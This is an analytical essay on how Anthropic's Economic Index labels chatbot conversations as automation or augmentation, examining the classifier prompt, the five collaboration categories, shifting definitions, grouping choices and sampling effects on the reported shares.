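# Labelling AI use as automation or augmentation, and how far the labels can be trusted

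## Where the distinction comes from and why transcripts are labelled

AI companies and researchers label conversations between people and AI models as automation or augmentation. In automation, a person hands over a task and the model carries it out. In augmentation, the person stays involved while the model helps. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published each label's share since February 2025 in a series of reports called the Economic Index. People have read those shares as early evidence about jobs and as evidence of how much control humans keep over the work. A language model assigns the labels by reading transcripts, and humans check only a small sample.

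Two invented conversations show what the labels mean. An office manager gives a model the minutes of a meeting and asks for a one-page summary for the board. The model writes it, and the manager types nothing more. A second manager starts with the same minutes and the same request, but then complains that the budget comes too late, asks for a gentler sentence about a resignation, and stops at the third version.

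Labelling the first conversation automation means claiming that the model did the task with little human involvement, and labelling the second augmentation means claiming that the manager and the model produced the summary together. Both claims rest only on what was exchanged in the chat. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, call much the same pair "doing-for" and "doing-with", and add that real working interactions shift between the two. Because each conversation gets only one label, the labels can capture little of this shifting.

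### Substitutes and complements

Economists drew the distinction long before chatbots, and they applied it to how technology affects labour rather than to individual conversations. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine might do. The same technology can substitute for labour, by taking over tasks that workers used to do, and complement it, by making the workers' remaining tasks more valuable.

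*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) uses this idea to explain why two centuries of labour-saving machinery have not put most people out of work. Most work needs several inputs at once, so a machine that improves some of them raises the value of the rest. Autor borrows the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product might need ten independent steps and be worthless if any one of them fails. If nine of the steps each succeed 90% of the time, all nine succeed only about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power), and care over the tenth step is mostly wasted. If each of the nine succeeds 99% of the time instead, all nine succeed about 91% of the time. The same improvement in the tenth step is then worth more than twice as much, which benefits whoever performs it.

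Autor's main example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines let banks run a branch with over a third fewer tellers. That lowered the cost of each branch, and banks, with some help from deregulation, increased the number of city branches by over 40%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards. Autor warns against treating this as the normal case. Tellers still shrank as a share of all employment, and a teller who could count money but not sell would have done badly.

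Sorting a cash machine's records the way Anthropic sorts chats would give an automation share of 100%, because every withdrawal is a complete task that the customer hands to the machine. That share would not show that banks were hiring more tellers. Whether the machine complemented tellers depended on the cost of branches and on what else tellers could do, and the records contain neither.

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models whole economies over the long run rather than single interactions, and its outcomes include employment and the distribution of income. In the model, firms automate old tasks while other innovations create new tasks for people. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages the creation of new tasks. Under some conditions the two processes keep pace with each other, though inequality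 still rises during transitions.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, cite Autor for the distinction and apply it to single conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. They sort these conversations into five categories, two for automation and three for augmentation. They partly acknowledge this large change of scale by noting that automating a simple task can enhance a person's abilities when the task is part of larger work that the person directs. On that reading, the first office manager's one-line request could well be augmentation in the economist's sense. Anthropic has kept the economic vocabulary, and its March report (Anthropic, 2026) defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI "complements the user's abilities". But Autor's complementarity concerned the value of labour, and a chat can be collaborative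 without raising anyone's wage.

### Levels of automation

The other root is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where the concern was control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote operation of underwater vehicles and asked how to divide the work between the human operator and the computer. Their work is the origin of a widely cited ten-level scale of automation.

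At the bottom of the scale, the person does everything unaided. A few levels up, the computer offers a set of options, then a shorter set, then a single recommendation. At level five it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At higher levels it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level ten it acts without regard to the person. Much of the scale concerns when a person can say no, but a chat transcript often has no such moment. The AI writes the board summary when asked, and the manager's approval, if there is any, consists of copying it into an email.

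Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, found a single scale too coarse. They separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. They wanted to give designers a basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and thought the choice mattered because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Under this scheme, the model did most of the analysis in both office managers' conversations, and both managers kept the final action, sending. The conversations differ in how much the manager steered the drafting, which is a real difference but a narrower one than the words "automation" and "augmentation" suggest.

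Engineers in this tradition also distinguished sharing control, where the operator and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other. This is quite close to the modern distinction between augmentation and automation. But an operator who handed a task to the computer was still supposed to supervise it by watching the displays and being ready to take back control.

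*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human used to carry out that function. Under the standard, designers should also keep operators actively involved, on the grounds that passive operators are badly placed to notice a fault and respond to it.

The labels come from two lines of research with different questions. Economists wanted to know what happens to the demand for labour, and engineers wanted to know who controls a particular machine at a particular moment. A high automation share could be worrying in one of these respects and harmless in the other. A firm might replace half its clerks with a system that the remaining clerks check line by line, which reduces the demand for labour but leaves people in control, or it might keep every clerk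 while all of them stop checking.

### Why companies turned to usage logs

Before companies published data from their own systems, researchers studying how AI would affect work relied mostly on forecasts and surveys. Handa and colleagues review the main ones. Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model to 70 labelled occupations and used it to predict which others computers could take over. Webb compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks. Eloundou and colleagues had language models help rate which tasks such models could affect. These studies all estimate what machines could do, without measuring whether people use them that way. Surveys come closer to measuring actual use. One found in late 2023 that half of workers in exposed Danish occupations had used ChatGPT, and another found in August 2024 that 39% of working-age Americans had used generative AI. But surveys are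 periodic and depend on what people remember and choose to report. Controlled experiments can measure productivity well, though usually in one kind of work at a time.

Usage logs seemed to fix much of this, because a company that runs a chatbot already has a record of what people ask it to do. The logs could also be compared with earlier forecasts. Webb had predicted that exposure to AI would be greatest near the 90th percentile of wages, while Handa and colleagues found that use peaked somewhat lower, among programmers and similar occupations, and dropped off at the top. Eloundou and colleagues had predicted that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for 80% of US workers. In the logs, about 57% of occupations showed use in at least a tenth of their tasks, although a share of occupations and a share of workers are not strictly comparable. Anthropic says it publishes such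 figures to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare.

However, Handa and colleagues go too far when they say their approach reveals AI use as it naturally occurs in the workplace. They left out business customers, and 23% of the conversations that passed their filter for occupational relevance were not for work. For example, a conversation about planning meals at home can count towards a dietitian's tasks.

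The logs now come from three kinds of use. In chat, a person types to the model in an app or on a web page and reads the replies. Application programming interface (API) traffic comes from software that sends requests directly to the model, such as a company's program that passes each customer email to Claude and files the answer. In an agent session, the model works through a longer task using tools, for instance by running commands and editing files, sometimes for hours after a single instruction.

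What a transcript can contain depends heavily on the kind of use. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic put automation at 77% of business use through the API, against about 50% on Claude.ai. Some of that gap may reflect the channel, since a program that sends one request and stores one answer leaves no human turns in the transcript. Agent sessions raise a similar difficulty. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations and sessions used for writing. For blog posts and articles written in chat or in Cowork, its agent product for general office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. For blog posts written in Claude Code, its agent product for programmers, the median session had a single human prompt.

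In that report, Anthropic also brought back surveys, which it had earlier set aside in favor of usage data. It concluded that "usage data only carries so much information" and linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions.

### From a transcript to a claim about control

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, and reading them would also raise privacy concerns. Handa and colleagues therefore used Claude as a classifier, prompting it to read each transcript and choose one answer from a fixed list. Their filter for occupational relevance is the simplest example. The prompt contains the conversation, asks whether it possibly involves an occupational task, and tells the model to answer only yes or no. It also supplies the opening words of the reply, so the model only has to add the answer. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) says it also generates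 its newer measures "by asking Claude specific questions" about anonymised transcripts.

The labels from a classifier of this kind depend on the wording of the question and on what the model has learned about words like "delegate" and "collaborate", rather than on word counts or a written formula. Changing the question or the model will probably change some of the labels, so they need to be checked like any other measurement.

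Reliability is how consistently repeated labelling gives the same result. If one model labels the second office manager's conversation augmentation and another labels it automation because the manager only gave orders, the label is unreliable for that conversation. Validity is how well the label measures what people take it to measure. A highly reliable label can still have no validity for a given purpose. For example, ten models might agree that the conversation is augmentation, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the manager had checked the budget figures.

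Review here means that a person examines the model's output before relying on it. The first manager reviews the summary by comparing it with the minutes before sending it to the board. The comparison can happen in the chat window or on paper. Oversight is broader and means being able to notice, correct or stop what an AI system does, and doing so in practice. If the summary goes out automatically at six in the morning and the manager reads it at nine, the manager may well spot a wrong figure, but too late to stop it reaching the board. The manager can still send a correction, so some oversight remains, but less than if the manager had to approve the email first.

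Greater involvement in a conversation also doesn't always mean more careful review. The second manager came back twice with changes, one about order and one about tone, but may never have looked at a number. The first manager typed one sentence and may have checked everything. In that case, a classifier given only the two conversations would label the more careful manager's use as automation.

Getting from logs to a statement about human control takes three inferences. The first goes from transcript to label, and it depends on the categories, the prompt and the model that applies them. The second goes from labels to a percentage, such as the 57% augmentation and 43% automation that Handa and colleagues reported for a week in December 2024. That percentage depends on which conversations are sampled and on whether the unit is a whole conversation, a single request or an entire agent session.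 A figure that is correct for Claude.ai can be wrong for the API. The third inference goes from the percentage to the statement about human control.

The third inference is from the percentage to how people review and oversee the work, and commentators tend to make it without noticing. PYMNTS ran a news item on Anthropic's analysis of transcripts from November 2025 under the headline *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Yet Handa and colleagues had conceded in the first of these studies that their method cannot capture how people use the outputs. An augmentation share would support such a headline only if evidence other than the label showed that the people in augmentation conversations were overseeing the work.

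## The five categories and the prompt that assigns them

For their February 2025 paper, Handa and colleagues drew up five categories for labelling transcripts. Anthropic has kept the names in its later reports, but not the definitions.

| Category | Group | What the user does | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a complete task, with minimal interaction | Asks the model to put technical documentation into Markdown, a simple text format |
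| Feedback Loop | Automation | Goes back and forth with the model, mainly passing on feedback from the environment | Reports an error in a Python script, then a different error |
| Task Iteration | Augmentation | Goes back and forth with the model, refining its output | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks understanding rather than a finished task | Asks how neural networks work |
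| Validation | Augmentation | Asks the model to check the user's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

The "environment" is whatever happens when the user tries out the model's work outside the chat, such as a program crashing. Feedback Loop and Task Iteration look alike in a transcript because the user keeps coming back in both. In a Feedback Loop the user mostly relays what the computer reported, whereas in Task Iteration the user gives opinions about the output. Handa and colleagues presumably count Feedback Loop as automation because a person who only relays error messages contributes little to the fix.

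Directive, Feedback Loop and Task Iteration depend on how the user behaves during a conversation, while Learning and Validation depend on what the user wants from it. Someone who asks how neural networks work, reads the answer and leaves has interacted as little as someone who asks for a document in Markdown, yet the first conversation counts as augmentation and the second as automation. The augmentation share can therefore include conversations with no collaboration in any ordinary sense. For instance, Handa and colleagues found many requests for advice on digestive health among the Learning conversations. A person who asks about stomach pain and acts on the answer hasn't worked on anything with the model.

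The conversations in each category covered a narrower range of tasks than the definition allows. Most Directive conversations involved writing or other content, with business emails and geometry problems also common. Task Iteration often involved web pages, résumés and cover letters. Validation, the smallest category, consisted almost entirely of conversations about translation, although the paper's example is a database query.

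The vast majority of Feedback Loop conversations were about code, with users repeatedly relaying the errors they got. In practice, the category was largely a label for debugging in a chat window, and it depends on the user having to run the code. An agent that runs the code reads the errors itself, so the same debugging job becomes Directive. Both categories count as automation, so the overall automation share stays the same, but anyone who tracks only the Directive share would see a rise in delegation.

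### What the classifier has to do

Handa and colleagues print the full prompt, which is under 300 words long, in an appendix. The transcript comes first, followed by the task, which is to find the conversation's "primary collaboration pattern" by focusing on "how the human structures their requests" and engages with the AI. The label doesn't depend on the quality of the AI's answers. That is reasonable for a measure of human involvement, but it means the label is often based on very little text, since a user can type one line and get a page back.

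The five definitions follow, at one line each. The prompt contains no examples, so the classifier doesn't see the marketing strategy or the Python script that the paper uses as illustrations. The prompt also doesn't contain the words "automation" or "augmentation". The classifier returns a name such as "Learning", and the researchers later combine the counts for each name into two groups. The labelling therefore doesn't require knowledge of the economic debate, and anyone who disagrees with the grouping can redo it without running the model again.

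The five options always appear in the same order, with Directive first. Handa and colleagues shuffled the options each time for another question, about which occupational skills the model displayed, to avoid bias from their order, but they show no shuffling in the prompt for collaboration patterns. With only five options, the effect of order may well be small.

Next, the classifier must choose one category, but the prompt's criteria are loose. The category should be the "primary" pattern, then the one "most representative" of the user's response, and then, if several patterns are present, the one that appears most frequently. The most representative pattern in a conversation may not be the most frequent. The prompt also doesn't specify what to count. The user's turn is the natural unit, but counting turns gives a two-word follow-up as much weight as a page of instructions.

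The prompt tells the classifier to answer "None" if it is unsure or lacks context, and to do so "liberally", because the task will be possible for only some conversations. "None" seems to be rare, however. According to Anthropic's January 2026 report, 56% of conversations in the January 2025 data counted as augmentation and 41% as automation, which leaves about 3% in neither group. The 57% and 43% in the original paper add up to 100%, so they apparently exclude those conversations. On Claude.ai the unclassified share was 3.9% in August 2025 and 3.0% in November. A classifier that followed the instruction would probably answer "None" more often, because many ordinary conversations fit two categories at once, though perhaps 97% of conversations really do have a clear pattern.

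Before answering, the model writes two or three sentences of reasoning and cites examples from the conversation. This technique, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improves a model's answers. When Anthropic built nine further classifiers for the January 2026 report, however, it tested each with and without written reasoning and kept the reasoning for only the three where it substantially improved performance. Anthropic also found that a simple classifier sometimes came closer to human ratings than a complex one. A short prompt with one-line definitions can therefore work in principle, provided that the definitions can separate the cases that come up.

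### Hard cases

Many conversations are presumably easy to label, and human raters judged that 90.7% of a small sample had the best of the five labels. But it is easy to invent harder ones, and applying the original definitions to them is a fair test of the wording, even if a model might sometimes choose a different label.

A one-shot translation is among the easiest conversations to label. The user pastes a paragraph, asks for it in French and leaves, so the conversation is Directive. Anthropic uses almost the same example in its January 2026 report, noting that the request is high in automation but low in AI autonomy, which is rated separately, because it leaves the model few decisions. If the user had translated the paragraph first and asked the model to check it, the conversation would be Validation and would count as augmentation, even though the final French paragraph might be the same.

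A pasted error message is harder to classify than the paper's example suggests. Suppose a user posts a script with an error, the model's first fix works, and the user never returns. Directive fits better than Feedback Loop because there was no iteration, though both count as automation. But the user wrote the script and wants help with a fault in it, which is close to the paper's example of Validation, where someone who has written a database query asks the model to check the logic and suggest improvements. The same programmer might type "fix this" or "what's wrong with this?", and the first would probably count towards automation and the second towards augmentation.

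A user who types "make it more casual" after the model has drafted an email is refining the model's output, which is the definition of Task Iteration. But with only one such remark, the conversation has two user turns, one that delegates a task and one that adjusts the result, so the frequency rule gives a tie. A classifier could reasonably answer Directive, because one short remark is still minimal interaction. The original wording does not support Feedback Loop, because the request comes from the user's taste and not from an error that came up when the output was used.

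The frequency rule works less well for longer conversations that change pattern. For example, a charity worker planning a survey might ask three questions about sampling and then have the model write the whole questionnaire. Three of the four turns are Learning, so the conversation counts as augmentation, but what the charity will use is the questionnaire, which came from a single delegated request. If the worker had requested it in a new chat, that chat would have been Directive.

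The rule can also err in the opposite direction. If someone spends an hour and four turns on one difficult paragraph of a grant application, then asks for five routine emails in the same chat, the rule labels the conversation Directive because it goes by count.

Another problem is that the categories can understate the involvement of a user who sends a detailed specification in one message. Suppose an engineer writes 800 words specifying a program's input formats, the errors it must handle and the tests it must pass. The model writes the program and the conversation ends. By the original definitions this is Directive, since the engineer delegated a complete task with minimal interaction. A colleague who starts with "write me a program to clean up this data" and supplies the same requirements over the next six turns gets Task Iteration, though the engineer probably thought harder about the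 task and left the model less to decide. The prompt's instruction to consider how users structure their requests might have captured this effort, but none of the five definitions accounts for involvement that comes entirely before the first reply.

This kind of request may be common in business use. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic compared different kinds of task that API customers gave the model, and found that a 1% increase in input length went with a 0.38% increase in output length. Anthropic concluded that complex work depends on supplying the model with the right information. Software assembles some of that information automatically, so long inputs aren't proof of human effort, but counting only the turns after the first message would still miss much of what goes into a task.

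A student might ask the model to solve a geometry problem and explain each step. The definition of Learning covers users who seek understanding "rather than direct task completion", which assumes that people want one or the other, but this student has asked for both. The two are especially hard to separate in geometry, because a proof explains why something is true. Handa and colleagues found a high percentage of Directive conversations in a cluster of requests described as solving geometry problems "with calculations and proofs", so the classifier evidently often treated these requests as delegation. Some of those students may have copied out the answer and others may have studied it, and their transcripts could be identical. The word "explain" would probably make a Learning label more likely, though a student who wants to hand in a convincing answer has reason to type it too.

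The geometry problem is hard to classify because its label depends on the user's purpose, which the transcript may not reveal, and a better prompt could do little about that. The survey and the specification are hard because the scheme gives each conversation only one label and measures the user's involvement by what happens after the first request. Anthropic could change both rules, and the definitions have since changed, though not in this way.

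### How the definitions moved

In the September 2025 report, Anthropic gave new one-line definitions of all five categories. The largest change was to Feedback Loop, in which users now "automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed". The definition no longer mentions the environment, so the category could include a user who complains about the tone of a draft as well as one who reports an error message.

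That leaves very little to separate it from Task Iteration, in which users "iterate on tasks collaboratively with Claude". In both, the user returns with comments, and the definitions differ only in that one contains the word "automate" and the other "collaboratively". The categories are supposed to establish whether a conversation is automation or collaboration, but someone sorting a conversation by these definitions would already have to know the answer. The February wording was easier to apply, because a reader can usually tell from a transcript whether the user is passing on an error message.

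The definition of learning also became broader. It now covered users who ask for "information or explanations about various topics", and it no longer contrasted learning with completing a task. A request for a museum's opening hours, which was not obviously a search for understanding under the first definition, fits easily under the second and so counts as augmentation. Anthropic repeated the September definitions in a footnote to its January 2026 report.

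By June 2026 Anthropic was illustrating Feedback Loop with an email edit in which the user goes on to request "make it more casual". This is the hard case described above, and the original prompt would seem to make it Task Iteration or, less plausibly, Directive. The example also fits poorly with Anthropic's January 2026 report, which identified prominent words in the descriptions of the kinds of task and request with the highest share of each label. "Edit", "rewrite" and "revise" went with Task Iteration, while "create", "develop" and "draft" went with Directive. These words are only a rough guide, because they came from summaries of requests and standard lists of job tasks, not from what users typed. Still, they suggest that in November 2025 the classifier was labelling a good deal of editing as augmentation.

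One explanation for the June example is that Anthropic rewrote the prompt. If so, some conversations that used to count as augmentation now count as automation, and figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Another is that the prompt is much the same and the example was badly chosen, in which case the numbers are unaffected but readers will misunderstand them. The description in a report can differ from the instructions the classifier receives, so changes in the published wording don't prove that the measurement changed.

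In general, the June report counts conversations as automated when the user asks the model to complete a task "with little to no input". This partly explains the example, because an email with one small adjustment is close enough to full delegation to count as automated. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic that uses the company's data to measure how exposed occupations are to AI, similarly describes Feedback Loop as a task that the model performs "with only small tweaks or input from the user" and keeps it under automation.

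Feedback Loop began as a category about the source of the user's feedback and has become, at least in these descriptions, a category about its amount. The newer definition is coherent, but it can classify the same conversation differently. A programmer who pastes in twenty error messages over an afternoon clearly fits the first definition but fits the second poorly, because twenty messages are hardly small input. A manager who asks once for a friendlier email fits only the second. Interpreting the automation share from a particular year therefore requires the prompt from that year.

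### What the grouping decides

People who agree on the labels must still decide which ones count as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) shows how much depends on this decision. Jadhav and Danve tested four language models on tasks covering 35 occupational skills and compared the results with Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude. Based on usage patterns across 3,364 tasks, they report that 78.7% of interactions are augmentation and 21.3% are automation.

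Their automation figure contains only Directive. They count Feedback Loop, at 32.5%, as the most common form of augmentation and describe it as people iteratively refining the AI's outputs, which is almost exactly how the original prompt defines Task Iteration. Anthropic counts Feedback Loop as automation. Grouped that way, the same numbers give 53.8% automation (21.3 plus 32.5) and 46.2% augmentation. Every conversation keeps its label, but a ratio of nearly four to one in favor of augmentation becomes a narrow majority for automation.

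The difference matters because Jadhav and Danve conclude that AI is overwhelmingly used to enhance human work and that the data challenge the picture of AI as a job killer. They recommend that companies train staff to work with AI rather than cut jobs, and cite the 78.7% as a sign that most use already follows this pattern. The recommendation might still be good, but the corrected figure doesn't support it. They also say Anthropic's research found that augmentation leads automation by roughly four to one. In the first paper, augmentation led by 57% to 43%, which is closer to four to three, and in the September 2025 report automation was slightly ahead.

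It would be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. Jadhav and Danve used data from releases up to March 2026, and by then Anthropic had spent half a year describing Feedback Loop as users giving feedback "as needed". A reader who had only that phrase and the category's name could easily take it for collaboration. Their grouping can also be defended, because a person who relays errors has to run the program, notice that something is wrong and decide when the result is good enough to stop. That person arguably has more control than someone who asks one question and believes the answer, which Anthropic counts as augmentation. However, Jadhav and Danve present their split as consistent with Anthropic's analysis instead of arguing for a new grouping, even though their split uses a different definition of automation.

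Anthropic's own headline figures also depend heavily on where Feedback Loop is placed, though to a lesser extent. In the January 2025 data, 41% of conversations were automation, made up of 27% Directive and about 14% Feedback Loop. Counting Feedback Loop as augmentation would have changed the split from 56% augmentation and 41% automation to about 70% and 27%. In August 2025, the choice determined which group was larger. Automation stood at 49% and augmentation at 47%, and Anthropic highlighted that automation led for the first time. Directive made up 39% of conversations, so counting Feedback Loop as augmentation would have put augmentation ahead by about 57% to 39%.

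Learning is just as open to dispute. It could reasonably be left out of both groups, since a person who wants to know how something works often has no task for the model to take over or help with. Handa and colleagues had grounds for counting it as augmentation, because understanding enhances a person's abilities. But a reader who takes "augmentation" to mean people and models working together would need to subtract Learning from the augmentation total. This is easy to do because Anthropic publishes each category's share separately, and those five shares are more informative than the two totals.

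### Automated tasks and augmented workers

Even if everyone agreed on the grouping, automation and augmentation might not be opposites. Several economists, including Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, and Autor and Thompson in 2025, have argued that automating a task can augment the worker. If they are right, a scheme that sorts every conversation into one or the other is misconceived.

The argument starts by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A property manager might spend two days a week on bookkeeping and the rest negotiating contracts and dealing with the people involved. If a model takes over the bookkeeping completely, all the conversations in which it does that work are labelled Directive. The manager gains from this full automation of a task, because it frees two days a week for negotiation, which is harder to learn and probably better paid. If the model took over the negotiation instead,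 the conversations would have the same label, but the manager would lose the more valuable part of the job.

In the January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Property managers would move towards more skilled work, for the reason just given. Travel agents would move towards less skilled work, because they would lose complex trip planning and keep routine tasks such as selling tickets and collecting payments. The exercise isn't a forecast, because it assumes that the tasks vanish and nothing else about the job changes. It still illustrates the objection, since the effect on the worker depends on which tasks go and which stay, and the label on a conversation contains no information about either.

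Anthropic had made a related point in September 2025, when it discussed why Directive use was growing. If the reason was that better models could complete more tasks, workers who performed those tasks faced a greater risk of displacement. If people were instead learning to delegate, those who adapted best might see more demand for their work and higher wages. Anthropic also suggested that workers who know things about their company that nobody has written down could benefit as complements to automation. The same rise in the automation share is compatible with all of these outcomes.

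The usual reply is that the label describes an interaction, not a job. "Directive" means that one person gave one model one task with little back-and-forth, which can be true whatever happens to that person's wages. This seems correct, and it means the categories aren't defective just because they don't measure effects on jobs. But it also means that nobody can treat a high augmentation share as good news for workers or a high automation share as bad news.

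Handa and colleagues don't entirely keep to this. They grant that automating a simple task can help the person who directs the larger work, but in their discussion they contrast AI as an "augmentative partner" with AI as a "replacement", and cite experiments in which partnership raised productivity while keeping people engaged in their work. They suggest that policymakers support collaborative tools where these have clear benefits and prepare for disruption where automation becomes more prevalent. That advice treats a conversation's label as a guide to what will happen to the worker.

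The economists' objection also applies in reverse, though this gets less attention, because a conversation labelled augmentation can replace someone's labor. Résumés and cover letters were among the typical subjects of Task Iteration. A job seeker who goes through six drafts of a résumé with a model is collaborating, and may well end up with a better résumé and more confidence in writing one. But if that person would otherwise have paid a professional résumé writer, that professional has lost a customer. The professional doesn't appear in the transcript, so the conversation still counts as augmentation.

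## How labels become percentages, and whether the trend is real

Anthropic puts automation at 41% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November. It took the rise as a sign that users were delegating more, and the fall as a broad shift back towards collaboration. But it also changed the model that assigns the labels between these samples, and for the August conversations the choice of model alone moved the automation share by four points. The eight-point rise is probably real but may be only half that size, and the four-point fall may not have happened.

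### From a week of conversations to a percentage

Until June 2026, each Economic Index report drew on about seven days of use. For the August 2025 figures, Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from Free and Pro users between 4 and 11 August, excluding any it had flagged as possible violations of its safety rules. Chance hardly affects percentages from a sample that large. The usual 95% margin of error for a share of 45% is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000,000), or about a tenth of a percentage point. The true margin is somewhat wider because conversations by the same person resemble each other, but it is still far less than four points.

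A bigger sample doesn't correct for an unusual week, though. Seven days cover the weekly cycle, which is large, but not seasonal changes. In its June report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Many students are on holiday in August and back at work in November, and the February 2026 sample fell in the winter break of some countries. Coursework dropped from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February. Anthropic found a drop of 12 points in countries where most students were on break, against 5 points where term was under way. There are too few samples to tell a seasonal change in the automation share from a lasting one.

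Counting conversations also gives heavy users more weight than light ones, so a group of very active accounts can distort a state's figures. In the August data, Utah had the second-highest use per head in the United States, after Washington, DC. Anthropic found that a notable part of Utah's activity seemed to come from coordinated abuse, with a much higher Directive share than average. The company's checks suggested that the abuse wasn't driving its results, and its earlier work had found little difference between sampling conversations at random and sampling evenly across users.

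The mix of users in the sample may have changed too. Anthropic describes the November sample as covering Free, Pro and Max (its more expensive subscription for individuals) users, but its *Data Documentation* (2026) for the same data lists only Free and Pro. If Max users joined the sample in November, they could account for part of any change since August.

Handa and colleagues kept only the conversations that passed their filter for occupational relevance, so their 57% augmentation and 43% automation are shares of work-like conversations. The later Claude.ai samples seem to lack this filter. They start from all unflagged conversations, and the data include a code for conversations in which the classifier selected no task.

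In its January 2026 report, Anthropic gave 56% and 41% for that first period. These differ from the original figures mostly because the newer percentages also count the roughly 3% of conversations labelled "None". Without those, 56 out of 97 is 57.7% and 41 out of 97 is 42.3%. These round to 58% and 42%, each a point away from the original figures, but the 56% and 41% are themselves rounded. If the true shares were 55.6% and 41.4%, for instance, the results would be 57.3% and 42.7%, which round to the original 57% and 43%. The change of denominator can therefore account for the whole discrepancy, but only for a narrow range of unrounded shares, and the occupational screen or a relabelling of the old conversations could also have contributed.

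Excluding records labelled neither automation nor augmentation changes the automation share on Claude.ai by only a point or two. The effect is larger on the API, where Anthropic labelled 77% of the August records automation and 12% augmentation, leaving 11% in neither group. With those records excluded, automation was 87% on the API and 51% on Claude.ai. The gap between the two channels grows from 28 points to over 35, even though the labels are the same.

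Anyone who downloads the data also has to choose whether to count conversations that weren't labelled as automation or augmentation. In the files, "none" means that the classifier found no pattern, while "not_classified" covers conversations that Anthropic filtered out for privacy or couldn't classify. Percentages within a task include both groups, so researchers who drop one, both or neither will get different automation shares from the same file. Anthropic's own figures also vary with what is counted. One chapter of its January report puts computer and mathematical tasks at 34% of Claude.ai use and 46% of API use in November, while the next puts them at 36% and 52%, probably because it leaves out records without an occupational task.

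Privacy rules affect the finer breakdowns. Anthropic hides any cell of the data, such as one task in one country, unless it has at least 15 conversations and 5 separate accounts. This doesn't change the overall automation share, but it does affect the September report's claim that automation dominated in 97% of tasks on the API against 47% on Claude.ai, because Anthropic counted hidden categories as 0% in the underlying chart.

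Suppose a rare task has 60 conversations: 20 Directive, 4 Feedback Loop, 14 Task Iteration, 14 Learning and 8 Validation. Augmentation accounts for 36 of them and automation for 24. But only Directive reaches the threshold of 15, so the chart shows some automation and no augmentation for the task. The error will usually overstate automation where Directive is the largest category, because augmentation is spread over three categories and each is more likely to fall below the threshold. The 97% also gives every task equal weight, although the least-used 80% of tasks made up only 10.5% of API use, and hidden cells are most common in rare tasks.

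Counting tasks also gives an odd result on Claude.ai. In August, automation led augmentation by 49% to 47% of conversations, but augmentation led in 53% of tasks. Both figures can be correct, since a few very common tasks can make up a large share of conversations.

### What counts as one interaction

On Claude.ai the unit of analysis is a whole conversation, however long. On the API it is a single prompt and the model's response, because requests arrive separately with nothing to link them. Anthropic notes that some of these pairs come from the middle of a longer session. For example, a customer using a company's Claude-based support chatbot might ask about a bill, dispute the answer and then ask for a simpler explanation. The customer would see this as one conversation, but Anthropic's sample might contain only the second exchange.

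Splitting conversations into single exchanges hides iteration, because "make the second paragraph shorter" is Task Iteration in context but can look like a complete order on its own. It also gives long conversations more weight. If ten people each ask for one translation and an eleventh spends ten turns revising an essay, 91% of conversations are Directive. Counted by exchange, there are ten translation records and ten essay records, so a classifier would find 50% Directive if it recognised every revision and 100% if it took every revision for a new order.

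The chat data allow a rough estimate of how much of the API's 77% automation share could come from missing earlier turns. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March report, gives the February 2026 split separately for newer users and for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. Task Iteration made up 24.5% of labelled conversations among newer users and 28.2% among longer-standing users. If all of those conversations were labelled Directive because their earlier turns were missing, automation in chat would rise from 50% to 74% among newer users and from about 42% to 70% among longer-standing users, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

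The comparable API figure was 87% among labelled records in August. On these assumptions, the missing turns could explain up to about two thirds of the gap between chat and API. The November figure of roughly 75% gives much the same result if a similar share of records went unlabelled. This estimate is close to a maximum, because a request for a revision can sometimes be recognised from the prompt alone, and because the estimate compares chats from February with API records from earlier months.

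The rest of the gap is harder to attribute to missing turns. Learning and Validation are usually recognisable from a single exchange, since a question about how something works still looks like a question without the turns that follow it. Together they made up 26% to 30% of labelled chats in February, while all three augmentation categories combined made up only 13% of labelled API records in August. Businesses therefore do seem to use Claude more for completing tasks and less for explaining or checking things, which is unsurprising when the requests come from software. But the evidence supports a moderate difference between how people and companies use Claude, and much of the larger gap in the figures may come from how the interactions were recorded.

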